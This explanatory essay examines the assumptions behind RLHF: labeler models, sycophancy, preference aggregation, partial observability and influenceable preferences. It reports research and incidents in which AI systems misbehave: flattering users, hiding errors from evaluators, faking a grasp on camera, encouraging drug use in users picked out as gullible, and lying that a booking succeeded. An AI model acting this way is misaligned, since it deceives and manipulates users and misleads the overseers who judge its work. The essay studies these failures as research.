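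Since the participants had learned the reward function, the researchers could calculate the partial return and the regret of every path. They then measured how well each formula predicted answers it had not been fitted to. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret formula typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return formula about 54%. The regret formula predicted people's answers better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because people could also call two paths equal, and no formula can get a loss below 0.69 on those pairs.

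The regret formula still treats labelers as rational judges who make random errors. It also requires them to recognise the best course of action, which is much harder in surgery or chess than in a game about driving a van. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they designed their game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones often were not.

### What comparisons can reveal

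Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips are always enough to identify the best policies if labelers judge by regret, but not always if they judge by partial return.

Comparisons from labelers who never make mistakes can fail to show which action is best. Suppose a safe action scores 0 points, while a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10 points. A perfectly consistent labeler who judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers cannot show whether to gamble. Random errors would help because people confuse two options more often when they are close in value, so the error rate would give information about the size of the prize. A scripted teacher that always picks the larger sum makes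 no such errors, so its answers lack this information.

The partial return formula can also fail when episodes vary in length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the task. If an algorithm learns a reward of +1 per step where the true reward is −1, the van maximises its learned reward by never arriving. In Knox and colleagues' grid experiments, the formula performed very badly unless they corrected for this. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2017 by making all episodes equally long. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness is part of the reason fixed-length episodes became common in preference learning, which would mean that a benchmark convention helped to hide the formula's fault.

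The choice of formula mattered less when there was enough human data. The researchers divided the 1,812 answers into training sets of various sizes. With sets of about 180 answers or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret formula succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the partial return formula, which produced policies worse than random driving without it.

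### Why the wrong formula often works

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examined what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return. The software then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which measures how much future reward an action gives up compared with the best action in that situation. The best action scores 0, and any other action has a negative score equal in size to the reward it gives up. In the example of the two walkers, each step toward the goal scores 0 and each step away scores −2.

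An agent that mistakes these numbers for rewards still heads for the goal, because the highest total it can get is 0 and only the best actions achieve that. It even learns faster than it would from the true reward, since each number already includes consequences that the agent would otherwise have to discover. This convincingly explains why the standard method performs well even though it models people poorly.

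The explanation holds exactly only if the best action in every situation scores 0, and learned scores are rarely that precise. If errors give some loop a total above 0, the agent can repeat it forever. If every loop has a total below 0, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated labelers, and the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them. The researchers warn against concluding that the partial return formula is safe to trust.

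### One score for a whole answer

When a reward model gives a language model's whole answer one score, there are no steps to add up. The calculation is the same whether the score represents the reward an answer earns or how far it falls short of the best answer, and the difference matters only if the conversation continues.

Suppose a user wants help with a tax return and the assistant asks which country they live in. The question alone provides no help, but a labeler may prefer it to a generic answer because it makes a good next answer possible. If the scores learned from such preferences are rewards, developers should add them up over the conversation and decide how much later answers count. In practice, they usually train the model as if nothing came after each answer, using a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained. But if people judge by regret, the score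 already includes the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring answer each time is correct.

The regret account thus offers a justification for a practice that developers had already adopted without it. But the evidence for the account comes from a game with a van, and a labeler who reads one exchange may have little idea where the conversation is heading.

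### Teaching people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the labelers instead of the formula. Using the van game again, they first showed people each path's partial return or regret, without telling them to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, both displays moved people's choices significantly toward the corresponding formula. This was only a proof of concept, since nobody can display these numbers when the reward is unknown.

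They next taught people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the formula they were taught better. But even though the people trained on partial return followed its formula more closely, the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the best policy from partial return.

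When people applied their training to a new game with a spaceship, its effect persisted for partial return but not for regret. The group trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and had less room to improve. In this experiment, untrained people fitted the regret formula better than people trained on partial return fitted the partial return formula.

The simplest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift toward partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes significantly moved people toward regret instead. The groups had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the results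 show that an answer depends on the question's wording as well as on what the labeler wants, and that researchers cannot reliably predict how a new wording will change it.

### Errors that have a direction

More data will average out labelers' random errors. An algorithm can correct for systematic errors only if it has information about their direction, which the labelers' choices may not reveal.

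Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. A person who always orders tea may like tea and choose sensibly, hate tea and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and order tea by reflex.

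Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what the person wants. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, and the explanation that the person wants nothing is simpler still. The observer therefore has to make an assumption about how people choose, which observation cannot supply. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of every reward and of the rationality constant β leaves all its predictions unchanged. Researchers rule out the reversed version by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

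In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a partly wrong model of people harms algorithms that learn a reward from demonstrations. They proved that a tiny bias can cause an enormous error in the learned reward if it affects exactly the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice because an adversary would have to design the bias.

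Their more encouraging theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise cannot make it attractive again. If θ stands for the parameters of the true reward and $\hat\theta$ for the learned ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where D is the average KL divergence between people's actual behaviour and the assumed account of it, and c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Halving D halves the largest possible expected error, so better psychology leads to better rewards. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, including with real people's demonstrations.

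In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from the assumed behaviour are harmless. The noisily rational account tolerates more of them than the assumption that people act perfectly. With unlimited data, it still leads to the right policy as long as people's most likely action in each situation is the best one, regardless of how their mistakes are distributed. But in a sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors in the reward. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' theorem, because it depends on the smoothness condition.

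Simulations suggest that ordinary biases can be enough to make reward inference go wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards using either a correct model of the bias or the standard noisily rational model. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. For example, when a short-sighted person sees only a nearby reward and walks toward it, inference with the standard model assigns too low a value to a larger reward further away.

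All four studies concern demonstrations, and results about what people do may not apply directly to what they prefer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained language models on human-written answers that other people had voted on. Giving more weight to the popular answers made the models worse at predicting how people write. For comparisons, however, a similar condition follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If most labelers choose the better answer in every pair, and the reward model can match how often they do so, it will rank all the answers correctly. A bias that many labelers share can break this condition by making the majority choose the worse answer in some pairs.

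### Agreement with the user

The best-studied bias of this kind is a preference for answers that agree with the user, which language models learn as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answer. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

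Sharma and colleagues tested whether labellers had encouraged sycophancy by analysing 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the labellers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

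But agreement is not always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore considered whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade answers in Anthropic's data and two other collections. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has labelers from five countries.

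The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena had a gap of 23.4 points for such invalid claims, while labelers in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on who judges, what they see and what the task requires, rather than on a general taste for flattery. Sycophancy also has sources other than labelers. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

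Training can amplify a slight bias in the labels into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the mechanism mathematically. Suppose labelers prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will score endorsement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that the language model endorses the belief 20% of the time before training, and that developers use a drift penalty with λ = 0.1. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, so the model now endorses the false belief 94% of the time.

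Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not. The reward models gave a higher average score to the answers that went along on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made the results more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. Across all questions, however, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training.

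Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on their own conversations, shows a large gap that fits this idea, though the collections differ in many other ways. OpenAI's experience with a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 also suggests that users' own ratings contribute to the problem.

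Labelers may also make more errors as the system they judge gets better at persuading them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted more of their wrong answers. A fixed error rate cannot describe such labelers, because training steers the model towards answers they misjudge.

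### One reward for many people

Even labelers who judge perfectly can disagree because they want different things. Suppose answers A and B to a medical question are identical except that B warns about a rare drug interaction. Sixty percent of people consider the warning clutter and rate A at 1 and B at 0. The other 40% take the drug and rate A at 0 and B at 10. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But if everyone picks the answer they rate higher, A wins 60% of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher by 0.405, so training favours the answer without the warning.

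The result would be different if people made the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula describes. With β = 1, members of the majority would choose A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the minority would almost never choose it. A would then win 44% of comparisons and lose overall. Once β exceeds about 1.6, the majority chooses A consistently enough for it to win again. As in the gamble example, careless answers show how much people care, and more careful labelers can make the outcome worse for a minority with a lot at stake.

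*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that ordinary preference learning combines people's judgments according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against all the alternatives. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B to A. With only these two answers, the reward model ranks A first. Now add a third answer, C, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between B and A. If labelers compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Which answer ranks first can therefore depend on which other answers developers included.

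Preferences can also be circular. If three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, points out that one person's preferences can be circular too, when a different quality decides each comparison. It describes an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and does not need a single score for each answer.

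Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared such methods by how much average benefit they can lose in the worst case when people's preferences differ. Nash learning has a much better guarantee than RLHF or DPO. But it would not keep the warning in the example. If everyone always picks their favourite, the data don't show that the minority's benefit is 10, and no algorithm can recover that number. Average benefit is also a debatable standard, since it assumes that one person's 10 and another's 1 are on the same scale.

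A developer who wanted to treat the groups separately would first have to find them. A 60–40 split could mean that two groups disagree or that everyone is undecided, and single comparisons from anonymous labelers look the same either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that developers cannot identify the different types of labeler from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs.

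*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into groups with different preferences and learns from each group's feedback. To test how well this copes with imperfect feedback, its experiments use scripted users with different preferences, whose errors follow *B-Pref*. These errors include answers reversed at a fixed rate and answers left out at random.

### When the simple formula is good enough

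Developers can reply that a formula can be useful without being true. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. The evidence supports this for tasks where people broadly agree on the goal and can see whether the system has reached it. The van learned to drive nearly perfectly under either formula once it had enough answers. In another user study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips from simulated control tasks and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, but the learning method still worked well with their ratings.

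The success of language models is weaker evidence that labelers are noisy but rational than it seems. When labelers prefer a trained model's answers 85% of the time, as they did with InstructGPT, training has clearly taught the model something they value. But if most labelers share a bias toward agreement, an answer that flatters the user also counts as a success. If 60% of them would rather not see a drug warning, removing it improves the win rate. Detecting such failures requires a measure that does not depend on the same choices. Wen and colleagues had one because their questions had known answers. For the drug warning, a developer would at least have to ask people how much each answer matters to them.

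## Treating the environment and the people in it as fixed

Asking people how much an answer matters to them works only if they know what the answer left out and will still want the same thing next month. Researchers working with the robot and game benchmarks had little reason to worry about either condition. In those experiments, "fixed" meant three things. The task stayed the same throughout training. The judge was fully informed, because a scripted teacher read the reward directly and contractors had instructions to judge only what the clip showed. The system being trained also could not influence the judge, because nothing a simulated walker does can alter the formula that scores it.

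Language-model developers recreated all three conditions in a new form. They drew prompts from a set list, trained on one answer per prompt, and hired labelers who were not the users. Leaving out the drift penalty, the training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the list of prompts, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is the reward model's score. Nothing the policy writes affects $D$. In a real conversation, the next message depends on the last answer, and the objective would be

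$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(x_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, y_t)$$

Researchers call the one-answer version a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The learner sees a situation, takes one action, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation.

This simplification came from outside robotics. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes it in earlier work on machine translation, where researchers improved a system from users' ratings and treated each translated sentence as a single action. *REBEL* (2024) gives the usual justification that a whole answer can count as one choice because text generation is deterministic, with each new word only extending the text. This is correct within the answer but leaves out what the reader does next.

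Hiring labelers who are not the users has mixed effects. A contractor who approves tax advice never files a return based on it, so the advice can't change the contractor's circumstances, but the contractor also never finds out whether it was good.

### What the judge can see

Researchers encountered the problem of a badly informed judge in the first year. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, which accompanied the robot and Atari experiments, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Labelers watched a flat video in which real and false grasps looked alike, and rewarded both. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help labelers judge depth.

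The researchers had taken the opposite approach with the walker, removing torque from the reward because nobody could see it. Both remedies require someone who knows what the labelers are missing. With the robot hand, a researcher could find out by looking from another angle.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when nobody corrects for the missing information. Their labeler sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value they expect under that belief. The training software assumes that the labeler saw everything. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s$, the software therefore learns

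$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[\,G(s')\,\big]$$

where $o(s)$ is what the labeler observes and $B$ is the labeler's belief about what produced it. Training then favours whatever looks good.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy makes the labeler overestimate its results more, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the learned policy makes the labeler underestimate its results less, but gets worse results by doing so. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

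One small example can produce both. An agent has to install a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the second installation with a setting that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure this way carries an extra penalty of 5 points, because people dislike having failures hidden from them. The labeler sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure, and the labeler suspects to some degree that it hid one.

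| After installing the driver | Log shows | True value | Apparent value, 20% suspicion | Apparent value, 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | Driver only | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Second installation succeeds | Both programs | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the error shows | Driver and error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the error is hidden | Driver only | −9 | −1 | −5 |

Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time and the labeler's suspicion is 20%. Attempting it with errors visible averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points. Hiding the errors lowers the true average to (11 − 9)/2 = 1, but the average appears to the labeler to be (11 − 1)/2 = 5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

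Suppose the installation succeeds only 30% of the time and suspicion is 60%. The agent should stop after the driver, since trying is worth 0.5 on average and stopping is worth 1. But stopping looks like a hidden failure and appears to be worth −5. In an example of overjustification, RLHF teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, with errors visible, to avoid the suspicion.

If the extra penalty is $r$, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the labeler's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is 50%. With no penalty it is 100%, so the agent learns to hide errors from any labeler who is not certain.

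Lang and colleagues proved that if what happened fully determines what the labeler sees, any policy that is best by the learned standard but not by the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and a labeler who makes only the random errors of the Bradley-Terry model, so collecting more labels does not help. The result also applies to DPO.

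The labeler's suspicion, however, stays the same no matter how often the agent hides something. A person who kept finding that installations with clean logs were broken would presumably become warier. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy would not be misled at all.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the software information about what the labeler can see and believes. With a simulated labeler, this produced the best policy in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal that people value the two differently. The method also requires knowing what labelers believe, which is hard even for one person reading a short log. They mention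 other options, such as adding a few expensive judgments from fully informed people or letting labelers question the system about what it did.

### People whose preferences change

A labeler who sees everything may still come to want something different. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

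Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action becomes $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and an action can change both the situation $s$ and the person's θ. The same action may be good under one θ and bad under another, so the designer has to decide which θ to judge it by.

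In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them is 100 points down after the first round, even after the second and 100 points ahead after the third. Over any period longer than two rounds, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

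A developer would not solve the problem by learning Bob's preferences once and optimising for those, ignoring any later changes. If Bob were already a believer when the developer learned them, the system would try to keep him one, even if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found a fault in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
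| The person at the end | Ignores any objection the person had beforehand |
| The person at the start | Holds people to old wishes, even when these make them unhappy |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI unable to do anything |
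| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick influence, and plans poorly |
| One version of the person that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version the person might become, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

They place ordinary RLHF for language models closest to the second standard, because labelers judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or authoritative tone may already have affected them. The same happens to Bob after a single exposure. Since training usually covers only one answer, RLHF also resembles the standard that ignores the future.

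Planning further ahead has mixed effects. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will offer clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait loses the user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to change someone and benefit from the change. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of mind, Carroll and colleagues proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the changed person can be kept happier on average than the unchanged one.

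These are toy examples with numbers the researchers chose, but they show that the mathematics can't distinguish manipulation from education. If Bob were instead exposed to a good book he expected to hate, the rewards could be identical, and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when someone changes.

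### Training on users' approval

Developers have good reasons to learn from users as well as from hired labelers, because users' ratings are free, arrive continuously and come from the people the product is for. But users also interact with the system they rate, so it can influence their judgments.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this can lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings, because users seldom compare two answers. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

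The conversations covered four situations. In one, users sought support for things they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the users could not see. In the other two, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time or raised political topics on which they had strong views. The model behaved well at first, apart from some of its advice on trying harmful things. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme opinions. In the booking task, it reported success after a failure or asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

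The researchers then made only some users in the support conversations easy to exploit. A short description of each user hinted at whether they were gullible or independent-minded. When 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The objective rewards this because treating the two groups differently earns approval from both. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

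The remedies Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the safety tests but otherwise did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

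The main limitation is that no real person took part. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for users who try something harmful to always enjoy it, as they do in one of these situations. Language models can also be wrong about what people like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Models asked to write more engaging answers added explicit reasoning, whereas the answers real users voted for stood out more for emotion and expression. That study tested models as writers, not as simulated users, but it is a reason to distrust any exact rate from a simulation. The 2% result depends less on realism, because it requires only that a few users reward bad answers and that the model can recognise those users.

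The experiment mostly shows a model exploiting weaknesses that users already had. Only the advice about trying something harmful could change a user in a way that affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues also point out that using hired labelers has an advantage, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share, such as their taste for agreeable answers.

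### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases where memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

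The tests before release mostly looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap in 2019.

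OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

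An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, as they do of clickbait, but it would not help Alice, whose long-term satisfaction is high because the assistant changed what she wanted.

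The episode is the best real-world evidence that users' approval can mislead training, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version with only the new ratings removed. OpenAI described people who liked answers in the moment that were bad for them or that they would come to dislike, but it did not report that anyone's preferences changed.

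### Conversations and agents

Since then, developers have increasingly trained language models as agents that may search the web, edit files and run commands before reporting back. The argument that text generation is deterministic does not cover this work, because the text of a command does not determine what the computer will return. An agent's actions, such as deleting a file, also change what it faces at the next step, so agent training brings back the changing situations that language-model developers had left out.

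Training can account for the later consequences of an agent's actions when a program can check the final result. If an early edit breaks the software, the tests at the end fail and the whole attempt gets a lower reward. This works for consequences the program checks, provided the agent doesn't learn to game the checker.

Learning from people has changed less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still describes many methods as treating prompts as independent. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook has separate sections on preference data from longer conversations and on tool use over several steps, but its basic account of RLHF still assigns one reward to each answer. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was so unstable that it produced no more harmful behaviour than training over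 one or two turns. This result is better evidence of the limits of 2024 methods than of the safety of long conversations.

Even a method that handles long conversations may treat the person as fixed. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user's preferences once, then use it to train the chatbot on simulated conversations. They include every later turn in the training but score them all by what the user wanted at the start. If the user initially approved of an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will keep encouraging it, although the user might have come to question it. To account for later consequences, developers must model how the conversation continues and decide whose judgment applies when the user changes.

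Agents also make it harder for the judge to stay informed. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight sees a confirmation message but not the agent's calls to the booking system. Lang and colleagues expect that evaluators will by default see less and less of what agents do, because more work happens in the background and checking all of it takes too long.

### How much of the trouble was inherited

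Developers can reasonably defend single-answer training. Many requests, such as summarising an article, end with one answer, and the simplification produced assistants that people preferred by wide margins. New batches of labels also keep a reward model up to date as fashions, facts and users' expectations change.

Collecting feedback repeatedly does correct for changes that come from outside the system, but it fails when the system itself causes the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories in the next round. Williams and colleagues collected fresh ratings after every round of training, and their model's behaviour still grew steadily more extreme. Fresh labels had worked on Atari because no agent could mislead the scripted teacher. New labels can correct a reward model's errors about what the judge wants, but they don't help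 if the system has misled the judge or won the judge over.

The idea that developers inherited their assumptions from robotics explains only part of this. They did not get the single-answer set-up from robots, and the team that ran the 2017 experiments reported the false grasp themselves. One of the critics, Anca Dragan, helped create *B-Pref* and is an author of all three 2024 studies. The case for inheritance is stronger for the assumption that preferences are stable, which Lambert and colleagues trace to control theory. Carroll and colleagues cite the 2018 research programme on reward modelling as an example of work that represents a person's preferences with a single unchanging function.

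Recommender systems learn from clicks instead of labelers' comparisons and have no history of training on simulated robots, yet they have the same incentive to shape their users. This suggests that training a system on the approval of people it can influence is enough to create that incentive, whatever benchmarks its designers used. With enough users, even rare weaknesses matter. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a weakness shared by only 2% of them would be present in 10 million people.

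Most of the visible damage therefore seems to have come from deployment, especially the decision to train on users' ratings. The inherited assumption made the damage harder to notice, because a reward model with no variable for the user's state of mind gives the same score to an answer that informs someone and one that wins them over. Measuring how much chatbots have changed what people want would require following the same users for months, and neither the 2024 studies nor OpenAI's accounts include such tracking.
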